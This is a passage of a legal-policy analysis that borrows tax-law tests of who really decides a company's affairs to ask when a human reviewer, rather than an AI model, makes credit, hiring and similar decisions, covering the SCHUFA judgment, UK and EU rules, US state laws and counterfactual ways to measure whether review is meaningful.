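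Chand and Malek (2019) explain in *The Relevant Economic Activity Test and its Impact* that, under OECD guidelines, the profit from a risk goes to the company that controls the risk and can afford to bear it. The contract alone does not settle which company that is. To have control, a company needs staff or directors who are capable of deciding whether to take on, reduce or decline the risk and how to respond to it, and who actually make those decisions. The company may outsource daily work as long as its own people can oversee it.

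The OECD's guidelines add that decision-makers should have relevant competence and experience, and access to the information they need. Signed minutes and meetings held to formally approve a decision made elsewhere do not normally count as control. If the German scientists choose the trials and the Bermuda directors approve them at a quarterly meeting without being able to judge them, the risk belongs to Germany.

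This test is stricter than the one in *Wood v Holden*, where an uninformed decision was enough. But it is imprecise, and Chand and Malek expect the subjectivity of such tests to cause more disputes.

### The agent who plays the principal role

The second OECD test concerns agents. A country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as a branch or a certain type of agent. Under the older wording, an agent counted if it habitually used its authority to conclude contracts for the company. Companies could avoid meeting this test by having the agent settle all the terms with customers and then send the contracts abroad to be signed.

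Since 2017, the OECD's model tax treaty has also treated a foreign company as having a taxable presence in a country if its agent there habitually plays "the principal role leading to the conclusion of contracts" that the company routinely concludes without material modification. The rule still excludes independent agents acting in the ordinary course of their own business. Many countries have not adopted the new wording in their treaties.

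Suppose a sales team in Spain persuades hospitals to buy scanners and sends 500 contracts a year to head office in Ireland. Head office signs them all, changing only the spelling in a few. The sales team plays the principal role in winning the contracts, even though only head office can bind the company. A tax inspector can tell this from the pattern of approvals, without knowing what the manager in Ireland was thinking. The result could be different if head office regularly rejected customers or renegotiated prices.

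### When an AI makes the decision

*AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* (Collier and van Elzelingen, 2026) examines how AI affects the rules that divide a multinational's profit between countries. These rules assume that every important decision has an identifiable maker who works in a particular country, though they do not expressly require that maker to be human. Collier and van Elzelingen argue that AI exposes how heavily the rules' decision-making tests depend on this assumption.

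Consider an airline group whose AI model decides which routes to open and what to charge. The model runs on servers in the United States, engineers in Ireland trained it, and a board in Singapore approves its plans every month without changing them. A tax authority could look for the decision-maker in any of the three countries, but none is a convincing choice:

- The servers do the computing, but the group could move the model to another country overnight.
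- The engineers shaped how the model decides, but they did not choose any route and may know nothing about airlines.
- The board could have refused, but under *Bywater* it would not be exercising control if it approved everything without thought.

It is also possible that nobody decided, and the tests don't resolve that case. In *Unit Construction*, Viscount Simonds refused to ignore the people in London who really managed the subsidiaries, partly because doing so would have left companies with no central management. With the airline, a court might examine the facts and reach that result.

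The wording of the rules also favours humans. In *Wood v Holden*, Lord Justice Chadwick defined the outsider who may dictate a board's decisions as "a person". The OECD's commentary on its model treaty similarly explains that a website cannot be a company's agent because it is not a person. Read literally, the tests might treat the board in Singapore as the decision-maker only because no other person took its place. The board would then benefit from deferring to software, even though deferring to Gould in the same way would count against it.

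In *AI and tax*, the lawyers Geale and Varrasso (2026) expect some high-level decisions to move from boards to AI. They think a foreign company could become resident in Australia if such decisions amount to central control exercised there. They also note that the Australian tax office's evidence requirements for moving intellectual property abroad assume human decision-makers. A court would probably prefer to treat the people who chose to rely on the AI, and could overrule it, as the decision-makers, because they can be questioned.

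### The lender's officer under each test

An inspector who applied the central management and control test literally would overlook the lender's officer. Under that test, control lies at the top, so the inspector would attribute the decision to the committee that set the cut-off, just as control lay in Sydney and not with the plantation manager. The distinction between advice and rubber-stamping is more useful because an inspector can use it to examine a single loan application, with the model in place of the outsider and the officer in place of the board.

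If the officer looks at each file, understands why the model recommended a refusal and agrees, *Wood v Holden* suggests that the officer decided, even if this took only 72 seconds. If the officer instead uses those seconds to check the applicant's identity, confirm that no document is missing and make sure that the model did not use a forbidden factor such as religion, the Development Securities case suggests that the officer did not decide. These checks are useful, but the officer has not considered whether this person should get a loan.

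Much of the evidence from the tax cases has a counterpart at the lender:

| Evidence in the tax cases | How a court or tribunal used it | Counterpart at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with the words "after consideration" | Gave them little weight | A box the officer ticks to confirm a review |
| Handwritten notes of a meeting | Found that the directors had discussed only legality | The officer's own notes on the file |
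| What the Samoan directors knew about borrowers | Inferred that they were not weighing risk | Whether the officer sees more than the score |
| Whether the Norfolk Island directors would have refused bad instructions | Treated it as a sign of real control | What the officer does with a plainly wrong recommendation |

Two parts of the control-over-risk test would help an inspector. The officer would need enough training to judge an application and would have to make the decision, so a skilled officer who never uses the skill would fail, as would an untrained one who guesses. But the test also lets a company outsource daily work. The lender could say that its head of credit controls the risk by choosing the model, watching the default rate and switching the model off if losses rise. That may well be true, and it may satisfy a law that is mainly about accountability. It does not satisfy a law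 that promises each applicant a human decision, because the head of credit never considers any individual application.

The lender has a weak case under the principal-role test. The model's recommendations lead to the refusals, and the officer routinely confirms them without material modification, altering only 4 of 10,000. Unlike the other tests, this one does not require reconstructing what the officer was thinking.

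A low override rate can also come from careful review of an accurate model. This matters less in tax, because head office in Ireland can review every Spanish contract properly and still owe tax in Spain, so the rule does not imply that its review was worthless. But finding that the model played the principal role in refusing loans would mean accusing the lender of breaking the law. An inspector could use the test to choose which lenders to investigate, but would need other evidence of how much the officer's review influenced the results.

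### What a limit on AI decisions can borrow

Four requirements from these tests also suit human review of AI decisions: the reviewer should be competent to judge the case, have the relevant information, actually consider the merits and have the power to refuse. Kostikidis's (2024) doctoral thesis on the same tests, *Residence and economic substance of subsidiary corporations*, treats managers' information, expertise and limits on their authority as separate issues. Separating them makes sense for AI too, since a lender can meet the first three requirements without giving the reviewer power to refuse. An expert loan officer with the whole file and plenty of time still does not decide if reversing the model requires permission that a manager never gives.

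A test of whether a human or an AI decided needs the OECD's stricter information requirement. Under *Wood v Holden*, an ill-informed decision still counts because a residence test concerns where a company made a decision, not how good it was. A director who agrees in Amsterdam to overpay for shares has still made the decision there. A limit on AI decisions usually exists to protect someone, and an applicant gains little from a human who can approve the application but knows only the AI's score.

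The decision-maker must also be able to use the power to refuse in practice. The trust company in *Wood v Holden* was part of a large bank, so losing one small client would have done it little harm. The officer may depend on the lender for a salary and may have a target of 400 files. If the officer has to write a page of reasons for each reversal and nothing for each confirmation, the officer formally has the power to refuse, but using it takes too much time.

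These tests reach an answer by choosing between people or places, and that method does not transfer to decisions involving AI. If the directors in Jersey did not decide, the parent company in Britain did, and Britain collects the tax. If the officer did not decide, the remaining candidates under these tests are the manager, the committee or the firm that built the model, although none of them considered the applicant. Naming any of them would let the lender claim that a human made the decision.

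A legislature can close this gap by adding the missing category. The law could treat a refusal as the AI's decision unless the lender shows that a particular person with those four attributes decided that application. The lender would bear the burden of proof, as the Woods did, and could not win merely because an inspector could not name another human who had decided.

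## Laws that already ask whether a human really decided

For almost fifty years, privacy law has reserved some decisions for humans. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

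The word "solely" in Article 22 gives firms a reason to have a human sign off on automated decisions. European privacy regulators said in 2017 guidelines that a token review would not count as human involvement. The EU's highest court did not interpret the article until December 2023, in a case about a company that denied making any decisions.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, on the assumption that people with similar characteristics behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong.

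According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The regional privacy regulator sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

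In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

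Whether a score affected OQ significantly depended on what banks did with it. The Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court held that because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a determining role in the refusal, and producing it is a decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA argued that its score was a preparatory act and that the bank's refusal was the only decision. The court saw a risk that firms could use this reading to circumvent Article 22. Under it, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA, having decided nothing, would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it, since banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

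This is decomposition, and the court defeated it without finding that anyone had planned it. A tax court applying the step transaction doctrine would have joined the score and the refusal into one transaction. The Court of Justice instead kept them separate and treated the earlier step, which involved no human, as the "decision". It therefore did not have to ask whether anyone at the bank had thought about OQ's application.

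The finding about low scores is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Missed payments lower a score and also worry lenders, so a bank employee who never saw the score might have refused many of the same people. Applications where the score and the rest of the file supported different decisions would show more clearly which one the bank followed.

Under this test, the same score can count as a decision or as mere information, depending on how the bank that buys it uses it. Verfassungsblog points out that the test is hard to apply, because SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a customer will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. American law already makes credit agencies disclose scores regardless of what the buyer does with them.

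Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers who advise companies, raise a different objection in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. They write that contracts with credit agencies typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone, so the court started from "a questionable premise". But the court's finding was about what banks did, not what their contracts allowed, and a clause that banks ignore deserves no more weight than the company constitutions that the House of Lords disregarded in *Unit Construction*. Boardman and Lölfing are more convincing when they say that the ruling does not apply to lenders who give real weight to other factors, though someone has to establish whether each lender does so.

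The lender that splits a refusal into a score, a cut-off and a letter would have difficulty defending itself under this judgment. Its officer changes 4 of 10,000 recommendations, which easily fits "in almost all cases". The lender could reply that the court was worried about arrangements with three parties, and that its own applicants don't face the same gap because it runs the model and can explain the score itself. But the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on that gap and would probably cover a single firm too. It might also cover a lender whose careful officers nearly always agree with an accurate model.

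### Later cases and the proposed change to Article 22

The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case about what a company must disclose after making an automated decision. Rijo reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must submit that claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would no longer be enough, but the February ruling did not settle how strongly a bank must rely on a score.

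The largest fine under Article 22 so far does not settle that question either. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. Uber's software had temporarily shut out drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently shut out some whose ratings stayed low.

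The finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch regulator therefore did not have to decide how much human review is enough. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If Uber produces evidence that people approved those deactivations, a court may have to decide whether those people reviewed them closely enough to have really decided.

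Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. That would matter for cases like OQ's, because the Court of Justice had described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A few months later, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among EU governments that appeared to drop the change.

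The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the law cannot change unless the European Parliament also agrees to a final text. Rijo (2026) noted in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* earlier that month that negotiations between the two had not begun, so the courts continue to apply the prohibition from the SCHUFA judgment.

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

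Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then rewrote Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, British law has defined a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put into statute what European regulators had said only in guidelines.

Parliament also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. A British firm may now generally let software make significant decisions about people if the firm tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

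British law therefore limits delegation by attaching duties to it, and disregarding a sham review works better under that kind of law than under a ban. Under a ban, an inspector who disregards the officer's sign-off still has to find a remedy for the applicant. In Britain, the applicant should have had the four safeguards, and the regulator can require the lender to provide them. A dishonest lender could then make the required human intervention a token step too, so the question of who really decided would come up again for the smaller number of people who complain.

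The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement requires a human who should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
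- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO's criteria resemble those that the company residence cases and the OECD's rules on risk suggest for a human reviewer, who should be competent and informed, really consider the merits, and have the power to refuse. The ICO did not derive its criteria from tax law. They are probably similar because anyone who tries to distinguish a decision-maker from a signatory asks about the same few things.

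The ICO is stricter than the tax courts about how often a person must really decide. A court deciding where a company resides looks at how its board generally behaved. The ICO's draft guidance requires the reviewer to meet the criteria in every decision about a person, and occasional spot checks are insufficient because they leave some people's cases unchecked. If the lender's officer studied 30 files a day properly and signed the other 370 without doing so, the 30 decisions would have meaningful human involvement and the 370 would be solely automated.

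The review also has to come before the firm applies the decision, and the firm should keep a record of the review. People who designed or built the system do not count as involved, because they did their work long before anyone applied for a loan. The lender therefore cannot argue that its managers decided each refusal by choosing the model and the cut-off.

Software that only applies a simple rule made by humans makes no decision of its own. The ICO's example is software that rejects a payment card because the business decided in advance which cards to accept. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that predicts which tenants are risky and blocks them. This distinction would probably protect the lender whose committee set a fixed limit on debt payments, but not one that applies a cut-off to a learned score.

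The ICO's own example suggests that a reviewer can agree with the software and still be meaningfully involved in the decision. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a personnel manager looks at the data and issues a warning. The manager counts as the decision-maker because they could have chosen not to warn the employee. The draft could therefore mislead a firm when it says that a human should review a decision "to ensure actual impact on the outcome". Read literally, this would mean that a careful reviewer who agrees with the software has not been meaningfully involved.

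The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* by the law firm Freeths. The Information Commission took over the regulator's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, the Commission still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The statutory test already binds firms, but the five criteria could still change.

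### Employers who thought they had decision support

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they used software to choose among job applicants, according to a legal commentary published by Chambers. The regulator's findings, published in March 2026, are the best available evidence of relabelling in practice.

Most of the employers described their tools as decision support. They said hiring managers looked at each applicant's score on a dashboard and chose by hand whom to take further. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concluded from the evidence that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers with many applications could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of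 applicants near the bottom.

In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

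Candidates rated green in the same process get a real human decision, because the manager weighs their scores and answers. An employer who describes only how the process treats successful candidates can honestly report that a person reads applications carefully, and an inspector who samples only people who reached an interview would agree. To test the claim, the inspector has to look at the people the employer rejected, for whom it has the fewest notes.

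The findings cover only thirty employers, and the regulator said only that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Much of its evidence was also indirect, since it inferred what managers did with low scores from how the process worked. The findings are consistent with a larger survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment staff said that they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, so its figure is only a rough guide.

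The employers seem mostly to have believed their own claim that a human was deciding, because they had a manager and a dashboard. This form of relabelling can happen without any plan to get round the law. According to the ICO's earlier work, some recruitment software was accurately labelled when it left the developer, who had not designed or marketed it for automatic decisions, but employers slid into using it that way.

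How organisations label their systems also affects official statistics. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that in 2024 only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making. It adds that many organisations instead classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support". The regulator infers that many of those systems keep some human involvement, and does not suggest that the organisations are hiding anything.

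That reading is hard to reconcile with the regulator's own recruitment findings from the same month. The regulator had just examined how 30 workplaces used tools labelled "decision support" and found that the label was often wrong. If the same is true in other fields, 1% is too low, perhaps much too low. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Most of the employers the regulator interviewed would presumably have told that survey that they checked the outputs too.

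The extent of human involvement matters for most automated uses of AI at financial firms. According to the same assessment, 75% of these firms used AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions. Only 2% of these automated uses were fully autonomous. A human had some role in the other 98%, but that role might be a long conversation with the applicant or 72 seconds looking at a score.

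### One hiring process under five laws

Legislators elsewhere have used different words to distinguish AI that assists from AI that decides. The red, amber and green case lets us compare them. Suppose the employer recruits in Denver, Los Angeles, New York, London and Paris, and the tool marks 600 of 1,000 candidates red, 250 amber and 150 green. The manager spends two seconds on each red candidate, or 20 minutes in all, and five minutes reading each green candidate's answers and CV, or twelve and a half hours in all.

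Colorado's law is due to apply from January 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" a decision. In their ordinary sense, those words cover the decisions about both the red and the green candidates. The colour determined the outcome for the red candidates, and it was also the reason the green ones got five minutes of the manager's time. Even if the manager then judged the green candidates entirely independently, the tool would still have chosen which candidates were in that group.

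California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager meets all three conditions for the green candidates. For the red candidates, the manager has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but analyses nothing.

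New York City has regulated such tools since 2023, under a statute that covers those used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. "Assist" sounds broader than anything in California's wording. But the city's rules narrowed the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies only on a score, category or ranking from the tool.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
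- The employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human.

The rules cover the red candidates if an investigator believes that the manager looked only at the colour. But the employer can produce a policy that gives the colour a weight of 30% and experience and written answers 35% each, so on paper the tool never outweighs another criterion. In practice the manager spends two seconds on a red candidate and considers only the colour, but somebody would have to prove that.

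Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, duties depend mainly on what a system is for and less on how a manager treats a particular candidate. Its high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. A system in one of these areas can avoid the heavier duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. This looks like the argument that SCHUFA lost. However, a system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. The ICO describes suitability scores as profiling, and the EU defines the word the same way. The tool would therefore be high-risk for every candidate in Paris, including those whose applications the manager reads closely.

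Those duties have not started yet. According to Rijo's article on the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a candidate in Paris has to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

| Law | Wording | Red candidates | Green candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | "Materially influence" | Covered | Probably covered |
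| California, from January 2027 | "Substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City, since 2023 | "Substantially assist or replace", as narrowed by the rules | Covered if the colour outweighed everything else | Probably not covered |
| United Kingdom, since February 2026 | No "meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk unless exempt, for example as a preparatory task | Covered | Covered |

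These results are readings of the texts, and no court has applied all five laws to the same facts. They suggest that broad wording protects against relabelling but also covers a good deal of honest assistance. Under Colorado's phrase, an employer gains little by calling its tool advisory, since advice that people follow is influence. The phrase also covers an employer whose manager glances at a score and then reads every application with an open mind.

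A small change to the tool could change the results in the table. Suppose the employer switches off the colours and has the tool write three sentences about each candidate, and the manager reads nothing else. The summaries may influence the manager more than the colours did, because they sound like reasons. Colorado's wording would probably still apply. In New York, the employer could argue that three sentences are not a score, a category or a ranking. In California and Britain, the outcome would depend on whether the manager ever looks at the applications. Under the AI Act, a summary looks more like preparation than a score does, but it is still profiling if the tool writes that someone seems unreliable.

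### Why nobody could count the violations in New York

New York City's law has been in force long enough for researchers to study whether employers obey it. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates about the tool. The summary and the notice should both be visible on the employer's website.

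For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but that doesn't necessarily mean the rest broke the law.

Wright and colleagues did not conclude that an employer with no audit on its website was breaking the law. The employer might not use an automated tool, or it might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool does not "substantially assist or replace" its managers' discretion. It might also know that the law applies and be ignoring it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those that decide it doesn't are not required to tell anyone. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because a missing report is not evidence of either compliance or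 violation.

The wording of a limit therefore affects both who has to obey it and whether outsiders can check that they do. When the city narrowed "substantially assist or replace", it gave employers several plausible reasons to publish nothing, and outsiders could no longer tell an employer that mislabels its tool from one that reads every application on paper.

The city government learned little more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is not very surprising, since a rejected candidate who never received a notice does not know there was a tool to complain about. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least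 17 possible cases at the same companies.

The word "possible" matters because the auditors, like the students, could not always tell which tools the law covered. But the auditors and the department had looked at the same companies, so most of the gap between one and 17 must come from how hard each looked and how each read the rules.

The students' results would have been much easier to interpret if each employer had been required to file a short statement saying whether it used a scoring tool and, if it thought the law did not apply, why. In New York, these statements would have divided the 373 employers without an audit into those with no tool, those with a reason that an inspector could check, and those that had filed nothing. An employer could still lie, but a false statement is much easier to punish than a silence that might be innocent. The AI Act similarly requires a provider that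 relies on the exemption for preparatory tasks to document its assessment.

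## Whether purpose or effect can show who decided

A short filing from each employer would show who uses a scoring tool, but an inspector would still have to find out who decides. The inspector could examine the purpose of the human review or measure its effect. Tax law uses both approaches, but they need adapting before they can distinguish a human's decision from an AI's.

### The argument from purpose

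The case for a purpose-based test has four steps:

1. A delegation limit allows a lender to use AI and allows its officers to agree with the AI.
2. An honest review and an empty one can therefore leave the same signatures, the same log and the same refusals.
3. The two reviews differ in what the lender set them up to do. One is there to find the model's mistakes and the other to produce signatures.
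4. Courts can infer that aim from the circumstances, as they do under general anti-avoidance rules, without relying on the lender's own account.

A court should therefore ask what the review was for. A regulator could then act before anyone had collected data on errors, and a lender with a well-designed review would have a defence if its officers performed poorly for a month.

The claim that the lender's aim will distinguish the two reviews is the weak point. A lender has to explain why it uses the AI and why it employs the officer, but honest and dishonest lenders can give the same true answers.

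*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for people who check whether a creditor's paperwork justifies a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not answered the claim. The tool raised users' average accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%. Almost any business would want these gains, so delegating work to an AI has an ordinary commercial purpose.

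Lenders employ officers because the law requires it, whether those officers study every file or none.

Human review can also become a formality without anyone intending it. The British employers who called their recruitment software "decision support" mostly seem to have believed that their managers made the decisions, so the employers would probably have passed a test of purpose.

A defender of the purpose test can reply that a court should ask why the lender designed the review as it did. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human supervision but in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Suppose a lender runs a trial before it hires anyone. Officers with ten minutes per file catch 75 of every 100 mistakes, officers with 72 seconds catch three, and the managers choose 72 seconds.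 That choice makes sense as a way to save money but not as a way to obey the law. Even if the managers only wanted to save money, they knew that their officers would miss 97 of every 100 mistakes, so they can hardly say they expected the officers to decide.

This reply is effective against lenders that ran such a trial and kept the results, but a cautious lender would skip the trial. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards a company could justify any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. Evidence of purpose can expose a review that managers designed to be empty, but the absence of such evidence does not show that a review works.

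### The argument from effects

The case for an effects-based test is shorter:

1. People want a human to decide because the human might reach a different answer from the AI.
2. An officer who would have confirmed the model's recommendation whatever it was does not give them that.
3. An inspector can measure how officers respond to recommendations without knowing what anyone was thinking.

The inspector should therefore measure the difference the officer makes. This argument suits a law that entitles applicants to a human decision, but it does not cover every limit on delegation, since a law may require a signature only so that somebody answers for the results.

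The most serious objection concerns a careful officer who works with an accurate model. This officer changes nothing on most days, so a test that counted changed outcomes would treat the officer as a rubber stamp. The case is realistic, because a diligent reviewer may add little measurable benefit to a strong model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it but did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The argument meets this objection only because its second step covers recommendations that the model might have made. The inspector has to find out what the officer would have done if the model had been wrong.

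Changing outcomes is also not enough. An officer who reversed refusals at random would change many outcomes without improving the decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes effective oversight as reducing both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention adds.

To tell whether a difference is an improvement, the inspector needs to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, show how hard this can be with a recruitment tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the tool's developer set as its minimum for fairness, yet the employer may still judge the selection fair. Similarly, a lender learns whether the people it accepts repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The inspector can avoid part of the problem by using mistakes that nobody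 would dispute, such as a misread payslip.

### A signature that is necessary and empty

The size of an officer's effect depends on what the inspector imagines happening without the officer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal positions. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when an officer must click before each refusal letter goes out. A person is a "switch" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them, as when an officer has an hour to stop letters that will otherwise go out.

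A required sign-off is a gate "however routine". If the lender's officer is absent, none of that day's 400 letters goes out, so the officer is causally necessary for every refusal, but in the same sense as the postage. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who approves everything without real judgement provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a careless one at a gate.

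Their treatment of an unused switch answers the objection about the careful officer. A supervisor who watches a decision and lets it stand makes no causal difference to it, but does ensure that a defective decision would have been stopped. An honest loan officer who confirms a correct refusal provides the same safeguard, while an officer who never looks does not.

Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's causal position from how the person forms a judgement. Some people could reach the same judgement without the system, while others have come to reason the way it does. A clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been reshaped by years of software warnings still relies on the way the software assesses risk, even when overriding it. A loan officer may likewise have learned from the model what a risky applicant looks like, and would then repeat some of its mistakes even without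 using it.

The account defines an overseer as someone prepared and able to reduce the AI's risks "substantially", but it sets no threshold, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough. Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on where the process begins and ends. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide which steps form one transaction.

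### The outcome without the AI and the outcome without the human

An inspector can use two counterfactual comparisons, meaning comparisons with something that did not happen:

- **The no-AI comparison** is with what the officer would have decided on the same file without seeing the model's output.
- **The no-human comparison** is with what would have happened if software had approved the model's recommendation automatically.

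Automatic approval matters in the no-human comparison. If the inspector simply removed the officer, the letters would stop and every signature would look decisive.

For a file on which the model recommended refusal, the comparisons can give these results:

| Officer without the AI | Automatic approval | What happened | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Refusal | Refusal | The AI changed the outcome |
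| Loan | Refusal | Loan | The officer changed the outcome |
| Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Either could have produced the outcome alone |

The last row probably describes most files at a lender with a good model, but it does not show who decided. The officer may have studied the application and agreed, or may have clicked without reading it. Only a larger set of files can distinguish these cases, because a careless officer will eventually confirm a refusal that a careful reading would have reversed.

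The first row does not prove that anything went wrong. The model may have found a debt that the officer would have overlooked, and the officer may have checked it and been persuaded. Courts that decide where a company is managed accept that directors can follow good advice and still make the decision themselves. An inspector should worry if the officer accepts bad advice as readily as good advice.

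### Two lenders with the same override rate

Lenders A and B each have a model that recommends 10,000 refusals. A's model is wrong in 100 of them and B's in 1,000. A's officers catch 75 of the mistakes and B's catch 30. The officers also wrongly grant loans to people the model was right to refuse, 25 times at A and 70 at B.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
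| Mistakes that officers reverse | 75 | 30 |
| Correct refusals that officers reverse | 25 | 70 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the model's mistakes caught | 75% | 3% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 50 | 1,040 |

Both lenders have an override rate of 1%, and in the no-human comparison, automatic approval would change 100 outcomes at each. But A's officers halve the number of wrong outcomes, while B's officers raise it from 1,000 to 1,040, so B's applicants would be slightly better off if the officers confirmed everything.

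To tell the lenders apart quickly, the inspector could create files for fictitious applicants who plainly deserve a loan, attach a recommendation to refuse each one, and count how many of those recommendations the officers reverse. If officers catch planted errors as easily as real ones, A's officers will catch about 15 of 20, and B's will probably catch one or none.

Blind second decisions need no invented files. Another officer decides 500 randomly chosen applications again without seeing the recommendation or the original outcome. If these second officers are wrong in 2% of files, they will disagree with the original outcome about 12 times at A and 60 times at B. About ten of the 12 disagreements at A will be the second officer's own mistakes, compared with about nine of the 60 at B, so someone senior must settle each disagreement.

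Rereading the 100 reversals would take less work, and it would show that 75 were right at A and only 30 at B. But it would miss the larger problem, which is the wrong refusals that B's officers don't reverse. If they stopped making mistaken reversals, their record would look perfect even though 970 people would still be wrongly refused.

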